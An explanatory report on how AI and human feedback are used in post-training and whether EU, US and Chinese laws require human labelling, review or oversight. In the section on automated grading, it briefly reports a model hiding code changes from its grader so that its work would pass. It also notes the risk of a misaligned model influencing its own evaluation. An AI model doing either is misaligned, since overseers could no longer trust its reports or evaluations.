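# Legal requirements for human involvement and AI-generated feedback in model training

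## How people and AI models give feedback in training

Companies train AI assistants in two phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Much of post-training relies on feedback, meaning judgements about which of the model's answers are better. People made these judgements at first, but developers now get many of them from other AI models, which often apply a written set of principles called a constitution.

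Legislators have taken an interest in keeping people involved in AI. A human-involvement clause is any legal wording that requires a person to give, check or approve something in the making or use of an AI system. Such a clause might forbid feedback from models. It might change very little, if people can satisfy it by approving work without reviewing it. Or it might leave most of the evaluation to AI and still give people a meaningful role. The effect depends on what the clause requires a person to do and at what step of training.

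### Human feedback

The standard method comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) noted that predicting the next word on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To train a model to follow instructions, they used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which earlier researchers had tried on simulated robots and Atari games. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and collected demonstrations of good answers for roughly 13,000 prompts. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 model to imitate those demonstrations, and contractors then compared the model's answers.

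Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a wool rug?" and the model produces two answers. Answer A recommends blotting the stain and dabbing it with cold water, and answer B recommends bleach. Bleach damages wool, so a labeller who knows this marks A as the better answer. The labeller's choice, stored with the prompt and both answers, is one comparison.

Training requires far more judgements than people could make one at a time, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what the labellers would choose. It reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The gap between two such numbers stands for the odds that a labeller would prefer one answer to the other:

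P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model first scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.9, the implied probability that the labeller prefers A is 33%. The labeller did prefer A, so the error (the negative logarithm of that probability) is about 1.1. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce this error. Once the scores reach 1.4 for A and −0.6 for B, the probability is 88% and the error is 0.13. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model this way on about 33,000 prompts. To save time, they had labellers rank four to nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

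In the last step, the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from changing too much, since a model trained too hard to raise its score tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Labellers preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

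Even in RLHF, people see only a small part of what the model learns from. They also disagree fairly often. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that reward models were 69.6% accurate at predicting the choices of labellers whose data they had not been trained on. They acknowledged that the method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of "human values".

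### A model in the labeller's place

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model compares the answers instead of a person. It receives the rug prompt and both answers, along with the question of which answer is better. The model might give A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, and those probabilities can serve directly as the label. The later steps, from the reward model to the reinforcement learning, stay the same.

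The best-known version is constitution-based training, in which the model that gives the feedback applies a constitution. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues developed it at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and described it in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Their models were far weaker than current ones, but Anthropic's present methods grew out of this work. The researchers started with an assistant that had been trained with human feedback solely to be helpful, so it would also help with harmful requests. They wanted to make it harmless without collecting any human labels about harm.

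The first stage was self-critique and revision. The researchers gave the assistant prompts meant to elicit bad behaviour, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The assistant named an app that would do it. The researchers then instructed it to identify what was harmful about its answer, and it replied that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they told it to rewrite the answer, the new version advised against hacking. The researchers ran four rounds of this on each prompt, using a randomly chosen principle from a set of 16 each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally an improvement.

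Next, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate "feedback model" received the pair as a multiple-choice question together with a principle, again one of 16. Under one principle, it had to choose the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. In a variant, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, which pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent. The researchers limited these to between 40 and 60 percent, because otherwise the assistant learned to give extreme responses. They then trained one reward model (the paper's term is "preference model") on the AI's comparisons on harm and people's comparisons on helpfulness, and used it to train the assistant with reinforcement learning.

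People supplied a good deal of the data.

| Data in the 2022 experiment | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts designed to elicit harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Prompts asking for ordinary help | 135,296 | 0 |
| Comparisons on helpfulness | 135,296 | 0 |
| Comparisons on harmlessness | 0 | 182,831 |
| Additional prompts for reinforcement learning | 0 | 965,442 |

By these figures, people made about 43% of all the comparisons. The paper's abstract calls the list of principles the "only human oversight", which is accurate for harmlessness but not for the finished assistant. The figures also leave out the worked examples that researchers wrote to show the models the task, and more than 18,000 further comparisons that crowdworkers made to test the results. When training went on too long, the assistant started telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to all sorts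 of hostile prompts. The researchers noticed this by reading its answers and rewrote some principles to discourage it.

Bai and colleagues reported that crowdworkers found the resulting assistant at least as harmless as assistants trained on human labels for harm, though how the two kinds of feedback compare in general is disputed. The researchers also called their own principles ad hoc and wanted a wider set of stakeholders to redevelop them.

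### Developer practice in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's constitution has changed a good deal since then, from a list of standalone principles to a long document, announced in January 2026, that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it describes. Claude uses the text to produce training data, including conversations, answers that fit the constitution's values, and rankings of possible answers. Those rankings are AI feedback. Anthropic sought input on the wording from outside experts and earlier Claude models.

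Human labellers remain part of the process. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report that accompanied its release, lists reinforcement learning from both human and AI feedback among the techniques used. It also describes crowd workers who select preferred answers, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes crowd workers in the same roles. However, its section on training data and process describes only the aim of post-training, an assistant whose behaviour matches the constitution's values, and doesn't give the number of human or AI judgements. Readers could calculate the human share of the comparisons from the 2022 paper but not from this section, which would make a rule based on that share difficult to apply in practice.

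Automated grading also has problems. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub that, during some training exercises, Claude had hidden code changes from the automated system that graded its work so that the work would pass.

Models also influence other models by writing training documents, which involves no comparisons. In one line of research, Anthropic fine-tuned a base model on documents written by language models, including fictional stories and texts about who Claude is. A legal clause about labels or scores would not cover this kind of training.

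OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's constitution is the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have contributed text, and a broad group from across the company approves the final updates. OpenAI intends the Spec mainly for human readers, whereas Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" because it describes the behaviour the company wants without specifying how to train models to behave that way.

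OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* described human feedback as the traditional "go-to method" and proposed written rules to reduce the need for it. The method in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) teaches a model the text of human-written safety specifications and trains it to reason about them before it answers. According to the technical paper, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *On Deliberative Alignment*, a reward model with access to the safety policies provides a training signal, and the procedure needs no human-labelled answers. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, compares this to RLHF with an AI doing the labellers' job. OpenAI now treats deliberative alignment as one technique among several. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes teaching the Model Spec through a large and varied set of examples of how its principles apply.

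The other development is the rubric, a list of criteria for a particular task, much like the marking scheme for an exam question. A model grader checks an answer against each criterion, and the combined score becomes the reward. *Autorubric*, a framework for this kind of grading, shows the division of labour at a small scale. *Autorubric* (2026) took 402 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria that experts had curated, and used four-fifths of them to train a small model, with a Gemini model as the grader. The run had 50 steps of 32 prompts, with eight answers to each prompt. That works out at 12,800 answers and roughly 95,000 individual judgements, and the grader cost about $12. The experts' contribution to the same run was some 2,400 criteria, which they had to settle only once. (The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then fell, so cheap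 judgements did not mean endless improvement.)

Experts don't have to write the rubric either, though *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), whose leaderboard the labelling company Surge AI hosts, argues for keeping them. It reports that expert-written rubrics produce substantial gains from modest amounts of data, and that the strongest model it tested met every criterion on only 40.4% of its tasks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by contrast, includes a prompt that has a model write the rubric from a question and a reference answer, sorting the criteria into essential, important, optional and "pitfall". In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, the rubric is synthetic and a model also does the scoring. The judge gives each criterion 0 to 4 points, and a weighted average of these points makes up half of the reward. The rest comes from scores for format, citations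 and search. In a set-up like this, people influence any particular score indirectly, through the design of the pipeline.

### AI-assisted evaluation

A model can also help a person judge. In AI-assisted evaluation, the labeller still chooses between the two answers about the rug, but first reads a note from a model. The note might be a suggested score or a critique, for example that bleach damages wool. The labeller's choice then enters the dataset, whereas under AI feedback the model's choice enters it directly and a person may never see it.

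The distinction between AI-assisted human feedback and AI feedback is clear in principle, but in practice it depends on whether labellers ever depart from the model's suggestions. If they accept every suggestion, the dataset is the same as it would have been under AI feedback. Researchers have studied separately whether reviewers catch a model's errors.

Both techniques are part of scalable oversight, a research programme on how people can supervise models on work that is too large or too difficult for them to check unaided. Bai and colleagues used the similar term "scaling supervision" for using AI to help people supervise AI more efficiently. They saw needing less but better human input as one advantage, and thought that people and models working together might supervise better than either could alone. They also cautioned that the supervising model has to keep pace with the model it supervises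 and stay aligned with what people intend, and that the approach risks automating decisions and obscuring how they were made.

Developers also depend on AI models in the tests they run before release. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated that same model and to analyse the results. The company thought the risk was small in this case, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the system meant to measure it and that staff may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

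### Where people take part

A clause could place a person at any of several points.

1. Writing the principles. A handful of researchers did this in 2022; dozens of people now contribute to OpenAI's Model Spec. Experts who write rubrics do the same work for a single task. A small amount of text governs a very large number of judgements.
2. Labelling. OpenAI's 40 contractors did this for GPT-3, and Anthropic's crowd workers still select preferred answers.
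3. Checking the AI's labels. A person can review every label, or a sample, or test the labelling model on questions with known answers. Bai and colleagues took the last course, with 438 comparisons for which researchers had already settled the better answer. The AI went on to produce 182,831 labels.
4. Approving a training run, or stopping one. For Astra, OpenAI set up alignment evaluations that can block internal use, along with monitoring that alerts people who can halt a workload. It paused work that did not comply with the new safeguards.
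5. Approving release. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had one internal team review and criticise the findings of others, after which the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safety standard applied.

These points require very different amounts of human work. Labelling took 135,296 human judgements in the 2022 experiment, while approving a release can take one. A developer could truthfully report "human involvement" in either case. More judgements do not necessarily mean more control, because a labeller who settles one comparison about a rug has almost no say in how the model turns out, while someone who writes a principle, or an executive who can refuse a release, has a great deal.

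### Two meanings of "human oversight"

The phrase "human oversight" covers two different activities. People can supervise a system in use by watching what it does, overruling it or switching it off, or they can supply judgements while it is still in training. *Human Oversight*, a draft glossary entry from the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab, includes both feedback during training and intervention "in real time once deployed". Bai and colleagues used the phrase in the training sense, for the writing of principles. When Anthropic asks that Claude not undermine human oversight, it means something closer to supervising a system in use, which is people's ability to correct a model and, if necessary, prevent it from acting.

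Human oversight of a model's training does not ensure human oversight of its use, or the reverse. A hospital could have a doctor approve every recommendation from a model that learned entirely from AI feedback, and a company could leave a model trained on a million human labels running overnight with nobody watching.

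## What European and American laws in force require during training

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, California or New York requires a person to compare, score or label answers while a model is in training. (China has gone further, with standards for human review of training labels.) Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known clause on human involvement, concerns systems in use. Other provisions concern training, but they regulate the quality of the data or require developers to describe the data. The official template for one of these descriptions explicitly requires developers to disclose AI feedback.

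| Provision | Who has to comply | Applies from | Effect on AI feedback in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Makers and users of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Makers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Quality rules for labels, whoever makes them |
| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Disclosure to authorities on request |
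| Training-content template under Article 53 | Makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Public disclosure |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the most advanced general-purpose models | August 2025 | None |
| Code of Practice | Companies that choose to sign | Voluntary | Disclosure to authorities |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make decisions about individuals | May 2018 | None |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | January 2026 | None |
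| California, Civil Code section 3111 | Developers of generative AI | January 2026 | Possibly some public disclosure |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | January 2027 | None |

### Article 14 and the people who oversee a system

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and many of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that a system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, or because its maker intends it for one of the eight areas in the Act's Annex III, which include education, employment and the administration of justice. Software that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk, while a chatbot that gives advice about wool rugs is not.

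The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended up to July 2026. Under paragraph 1, high-risk systems must be designed and developed so that human beings can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use".

Article 14 refers to development but doesn't require people to take part in training. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, has to build a system that people can supervise once it is in use. Paragraph 2 also focuses on use, since oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks that arise when people use the system as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways. A provider could train its applicant-ranking software entirely on AI feedback and still comply with Article 14, as long as recruiters can understand the rankings and overrule them.

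Paragraph 3 allows two kinds of safeguard, alone or together. The provider can build measures into the system, for instance a screen that shows which parts of a CV lowered an applicant's score. The provider can also specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it operates.

Paragraph 4 describes what the provider must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

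- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, the human tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

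These are abilities, and the paragraph doesn't require a recruiter to look at every ranking or at any fixed share of them.

In one case the Act requires human review of every result. Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. When legislators wanted every item reviewed, then, they said so explicitly and specified the number of reviewers, and they applied the requirement to decisions about people rather than to training data.

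The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Otherwise, they are free to organise their own staff and resources. The Article sets no ratio of people to decisions, so an employer could have one trained recruiter supervise the software for several offices.

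None of this applies to a model that grades answers during training. Such a model would be high-risk only if its intended purpose fell within the Act's categories, and comparing two chatbot answers about a rug is not such a purpose.

The duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet either. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the Annex III areas, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed that date to 2 December 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for systems that fall under product-safety law. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

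### Whether AI can do part of the overseeing

People can't closely watch a system that acts all day at high speed, so companies have a reason to let a second AI system monitor it. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how far Article 14 permits this.

The case for human oversight rests on more than people's skill. In *Better together* (2025), Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi call human involvement in AI decisions "a normative and political choice" that may make sense even if machines could do all the overseeing. They link human oversight to fairness in three ways. First, people may catch biased or mistaken outputs. Second, people can answer for a decision. An AI monitor might catch errors well, but it has no legal personality and can't be held liable. Third, people can respond with empathy to someone's circumstances, like a teacher who learns that a failing student is caring for siblings at home.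 Corrêa and colleagues find that the EU AI Act only partly achieves these aims, since it has no rules on how long oversight should last.

According to Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Article 14 "requires that a human be able to override" but doesn't require a person's presence. Bauer compares this with the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, under which adding a person to the process doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't overturn its output. On this reading, an employer need not have someone watching the software all the time, but a recruiter who approves every ranking and has no power to change one doesn't count as oversight. Bauer acknowledges that this standard is hard to enforce, because a regulator can see that a company assigned and trained someone but can't easily see whether that person could step in. He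 runs a compliance advisory firm, and the paper is mainly about contract penalties, but his reading closely follows the list of abilities in paragraph 4.

Oversight could also take place largely in advance. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI secretary that sorts a research leader's messages, drafts replies and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Approving each action would remove the benefit, so she sets rules and values for the system and specifies when it must refer a matter to her. She later inspects the logs and revises the rules. Baum and colleagues consider this "arguably in line with Article 14" and intend it to supplement live intervention rather than replace it.

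Their proposal looks much like a constitution, but writing the principles for constitution-based training would not count as human oversight under the Act. Baum and colleagues define human oversight as something people do while a system is operating, and they treat design reviews and audits as separate matters, so even their broad reading would not extend Article 14 to training. Gardhouse and colleagues are more sceptical about systems of this kind in general, and find the Act's oversight provisions ill-suited to AI agents meant to work largely without people.

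Practitioners have debated the same problem on an EU online forum, though their opinions have no legal weight. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Phiri and other commenters (2026) asked how an organisation could prove that oversight had happened. Remy Wehrung predicted that monitoring agents would record the context of each decision and check whether a person had a chance to intervene, and suggested that compliance may not require a human to perform every oversight activity. Mototsugu Shiraki replied that such an agent can verify that a step took place, but can't supply the person's reasons if nobody recorded them.

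Nothing in Article 14 forbids an AI system from watching, filtering, raising alerts or keeping records, but a person must have the power to disregard, reverse or stop the system and must understand it well enough to use that power. A set-up in which only another model could halt the system would fail paragraph 4. For biometric matches, two people must do the checking themselves unless the exception applies. It is less clear how much attention a person must pay in ordinary cases, because "appropriate and proportionate" is open to interpretation and authorities can't enforce the duty before December 2027.

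### Decisions about individuals under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains an older human-involvement clause. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but even then they can ask for human intervention, give their own point of view and contest the decision.

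Article 22 therefore applies only to decisions that have serious consequences for a particular person, and a training label has no such consequences. Suppose a model marks one of two sample assessments of a CV as better, and the developer uses that comparison to train its ranking software. No applicant has been rejected at that point. If an employer later uses the finished software to reject an applicant automatically, Article 22 can apply to the rejection, and it applies in the same way whether people or models provided the training labels.

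In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly, holding that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a decision when a lender draws strongly on it. Corrêa and colleagues cite the case as one of two in which the court linked human intervention to fair treatment. The ruling extends Article 22 from the lender's refusal to the score behind it, but that score is still about an identified person who wants a loan. The ruling does not support treating every label used to build a scoring system as a decision. If the training material contains personal data, the GDPR's general rules cover the labelling, but they don't require a human labeller.

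### Labels for high-risk systems

Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. It lists "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation" among the operations that providers must manage with appropriate practices. It doesn't specify who or what should do the labelling. The Digital Omnibus amended other parts of the Article but didn't change this.

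The quality standards apply equally to labels from people and from models. Datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. This could matter for AI feedback, since a model's preference for one answer is at best an estimate of what people would choose.

Bias is the most likely problem with AI-generated labels. A labelling model that favours applicants from well-known universities can repeat that preference across thousands of labels. Article 10 requires providers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, especially "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Providers must also take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. To meet this duty, a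 provider that relies on AI labels might have people check a sample of them. It could also use statistical tests or another model, because the Article does not prescribe a method.

### Documentation for general-purpose models

The models behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT fall under separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

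The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers to document how they trained and tested a model and to give the documentation to the authorities on request. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, this includes the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A developer that uses constitution-based training would have to say so, because the method determines which answers earn a reward. The documentation must also cover the origin of the data and the number of data points. It doesn't have to separate human judgements from model judgements, so a regulator might not be able to work out what share people made, even with the full file.

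Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", have further duties. Training with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations is enough to put a model in this group. The providers' documentation must describe, where applicable, "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning", which covers much of post-training. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act also requires them to evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. Neither the Annex nor Article 55 specifies whether a person or a model should give feedback or carry out the evaluations.

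Developers of open-source models don't have to provide the technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary of training content.

### The training-content template

Article 53 also requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain and covers every stage of training, from pretraining to alignment and fine-tuning.

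Section 2.5 of the template, on synthetic data, applies when a provider trains a model directly on the outputs of another AI model. One of its examples is "model alignment (e.g. AI feedback through reinforcement learning)". A provider that uses AI feedback must answer yes to the question about synthetic data, indicate whether the data are text, images or something else, and name any general-purpose model on the market that generated them. If it used a model that is not on the market, including one of its own, it must also give information about that model.

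Providers describe human feedback in their own words in section 2.6, which covers datasets labelled by people they commissioned, as well as human-generated data for reinforcement learning. The template doesn't require the exact mix of sources, so a reader can learn that a company used both human and AI feedback, but not how much of each. It also doesn't require providers to include a copy of the constitution or say whether anyone checked the AI's labels.

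The boundary between sections 2.5 and 2.6 is clear for ordinary RLHF and RLAIF, but less clear for methods in between. AI-assisted evaluation appears to belong in section 2.6, because a labeller makes the final choice, even if they accept every suggestion from the model. Section 2.5 also excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich data. That exclusion probably covers a model that removes poor web pages before pretraining, but not one that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

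The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can check whether a provider has completed the template correctly and demand corrections. Fines for noncompliance can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they placed on the EU market before August 2025.

### The Code of Practice

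The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers developers a detailed way to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Companies may use other methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

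Signatories to that chapter document each model before they place it on the market and keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years. They can use the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, in which they describe the "methods and resources used to annotate data" and the models and methods behind any synthetic data, in a recommended 300 words. They give this answer to the AI Office and national authorities on request, but not to companies that build products on the model. The form's sample description of a training process includes post-training on "a dataset of human preferences", but this is only an illustration, and a company that used AI preferences would describe those instead.

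The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models with systemic risk and explicitly allows some automated evaluation. Signatories carry out lighter checks, such as "automated evaluations", at chosen points throughout a model's life, and must complete a full risk assessment before release. They may use alternative methods if they can show equal or better safety results, so it would be hard to interpret the chapter as banning AI feedback.

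The Code also applies to constitutions, because Measure 7.1 has signatories report to the AI Office how they intend a model to behave. Chan (2026) explains in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that the report must include the principles the model should follow, how it should rank competing principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse requests, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation). Chan argues that companies must include any detail that could significantly affect systemic risk. For example, a rule against helping people obtain biological weapons should make clear whether the model may still give general facts about them. He notes that an earlier version of Claude's constitution had no principles about the model's autonomy, an omission that could matter for the risk of losing control of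 the model.

Chan also thinks the measure requires companies to have intentions for their models, so a signatory couldn't reply that it has none. This is the closest the Act and the Code come to requiring people to decide what a model learns. But the company only has to describe its principles, which one model could draft and another could apply to every training answer.

### California and New York

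California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

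SB 53 mentions human oversight in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The law doesn't require human oversight of training or regulate who provides feedback. However, large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms. If a company relies on one model to grade another, that arrangement could belong in the framework.

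New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to the Californian law, with a published safety framework and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It does not take effect until 1 January 2027, and it too does not require people to label, compare or approve training data.

Another Californian law, section 3111 of the Civil Code, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, including whether they used synthetic data generation. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), issued under this section, reports that the company's proprietary data include datasets it commissioned and others it generated using "synthetic distilled data". The law defines synthetic data generation as the use of seed data to create artificial data with some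 of the same statistical characteristics. Practice conversations written by a model could fit that definition, but a model's judgment that one answer is better than another fits it poorly. A developer in California might therefore not have to disclose AI feedback that it would have to report in the EU.

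## China's standards for human review of training labels

Two Chinese national standards, both in effect since 1 November 2025, call for people to check the labels that developers use to train generative AI. AI systems may produce labels, but a person has to check a sample of the ordinary ones and approve every one that concerns safety.

The labelling standard, GB/T 45674-2025, is *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范* (2025), roughly "security specification for generative AI data annotation", from China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). The service standard, GB/T 45654-2025, covers generative AI services generally and repeats the main labelling rules. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). State bodies, universities and companies drafted the two standards together. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud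 and Huawei's cloud business worked on both, and DeepSeek worked on the service standard.

### What the standards count as annotation

The standards call labelling "annotation". Clause 3.3 of the labelling standard defines it as adding information such as tags, categories or attributes to a data sample, based on the content of an answer to a prompt. Annotation can be manual or automated.

The examples in an appendix show that annotation also includes writing answers. In one example, the prompt is a question about how to download pirated software, and the annotation is a refusal with an explanation of the law and some legal alternatives. By this definition, both the revised answers and the AI comparisons in constitution-based training are annotation.

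Both standards divide annotation into functional annotation, which trains a model to carry out tasks, and safety annotation, which trains it to give safer answers. Comparing two answers about a wine stain would be functional annotation. So is the appendix's travel example, in which a user planning a trip asks about Beijing. The good answer describes the city, and the bad one recommends Nanjing instead.

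"Safety" has a broad meaning here. The service standard lists 31 risks, including discrimination, infringement of intellectual property, invasion of privacy and bad advice in sensitive services such as psychological counselling. The first group is content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system or harm to the national image. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), CSET's translation of an April 2024 draft of the labelling standard, notes in its introduction that the rules serve censorship as well as protection from physical harm and disinformation. Legislators elsewhere could require the same human review of labels for quite different reasons.

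### Who labels and who checks

Clause 3.7 defines preference annotation, the kind of comparison used in RLHF, as scoring or ranking by annotators, and clause 3.9 defines annotators as people. An AI's choice between two answers is therefore annotation in the general sense but not preference annotation. This probably makes little difference in practice, because the definition does not forbid AI comparisons and the rule on approving safety items applies to all safety annotation, whether or not it involves preferences. Clause 5 also covers the use of generative AI tools to assist with labelling, and requires those tools to comply with the law on generative AI services.

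The organisation in charge of labelling must divide its staff into four roles. Labellers produce the labels, reviewers check them, arbitrators settle disagreements, and supervisors spot-check everyone's work. All of them need training and must pass an assessment that covers the law, the labelling rules and the ability to recognise safety risks.

Under clause 7.3, the labeller and the reviewer on a task must be different people. The 2024 draft was stricter and barred anyone from holding more than one role on the same task. If a model does the labelling, one human reviewer would seem to be enough to keep the two roles separate. But the drafters evidently had human labellers in mind, since they describe labellers as staff who attend training and can lose their qualification.

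Clause 8.1 allows two ways of checking finished labels. In a manual check, people who did not work on the batch examine the labels, for instance by taking a random sample. In a hybrid check, software looks for problems first, and people then check its results by sampling or a similar method. The hybrid option lets one AI system check another's labels while people look at a fraction of them. Either way, the organisation must record who did the checking, when they did it, what they found and what happened next. It must also keep the old and new versions of each label it corrects.

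For functional labels, Clause 8.2 requires people to review only a sample of each batch. If they find inaccurate content, the organisation must have it relabelled. If they find illegal or "unhealthy" content, the organisation must discard the whole batch. The clause doesn't specify the size of the sample or the batch. A developer could reduce the checking by making its batches very large, but it would lose more work whenever a reviewer found illegal content.

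Under clause 8.3, at least one reviewer must approve the labels on each safety item. If more than 5% of the safety items in a batch fail, the organisation must discard the whole batch. Otherwise, it can correct the failed items and keep the rest.

The reviewer must be a person. SAMR's text defines reviewers as personnel, and the assessment method in CSET's translation of the service standard refers to a "full-volume" manual review and a record showing that each item passed. Assessors verify this by reading the rules and the logs. Neither standard sets a minimum time per item or has assessors plant errors to see whether reviewers notice them, so a log would look much the same whether a reviewer checked each item carefully or approved everything without checking.

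### From 30% to 3%

Only safety labels need individual approval, so the amount of human work depends on how many there are. The 2024 draft recommended that safety annotation make up at least 30% of the annotation for fine-tuning. The final standard recommends at least 3% of all annotation. For a fine-tuning dataset of a million labels, this lowers the recommended minimum from 300,000 individual approvals to 30,000.

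The rule on approving each item and the 5% limit on failures kept their draft wording, but cutting the recommended share by nine-tenths reduced the burden of per-item review.

The 3% figure is only a recommendation, since the Chinese text uses a word meaning "should" where the binding clauses use one meaning "shall". Assessors have to look at the share of safety labels, but it doesn't determine whether an organisation passes. The standard also recommends at least 200 safety items for each of the 31 listed risks. The total of 6,200 items is small relative to the number of comparisons in a typical training dataset.

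### Checks on training data in general

The service standard includes a separate test for all training data, labelled or not. For each type of data, such as text or images, people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must pass. Software also tests at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of those items must pass.

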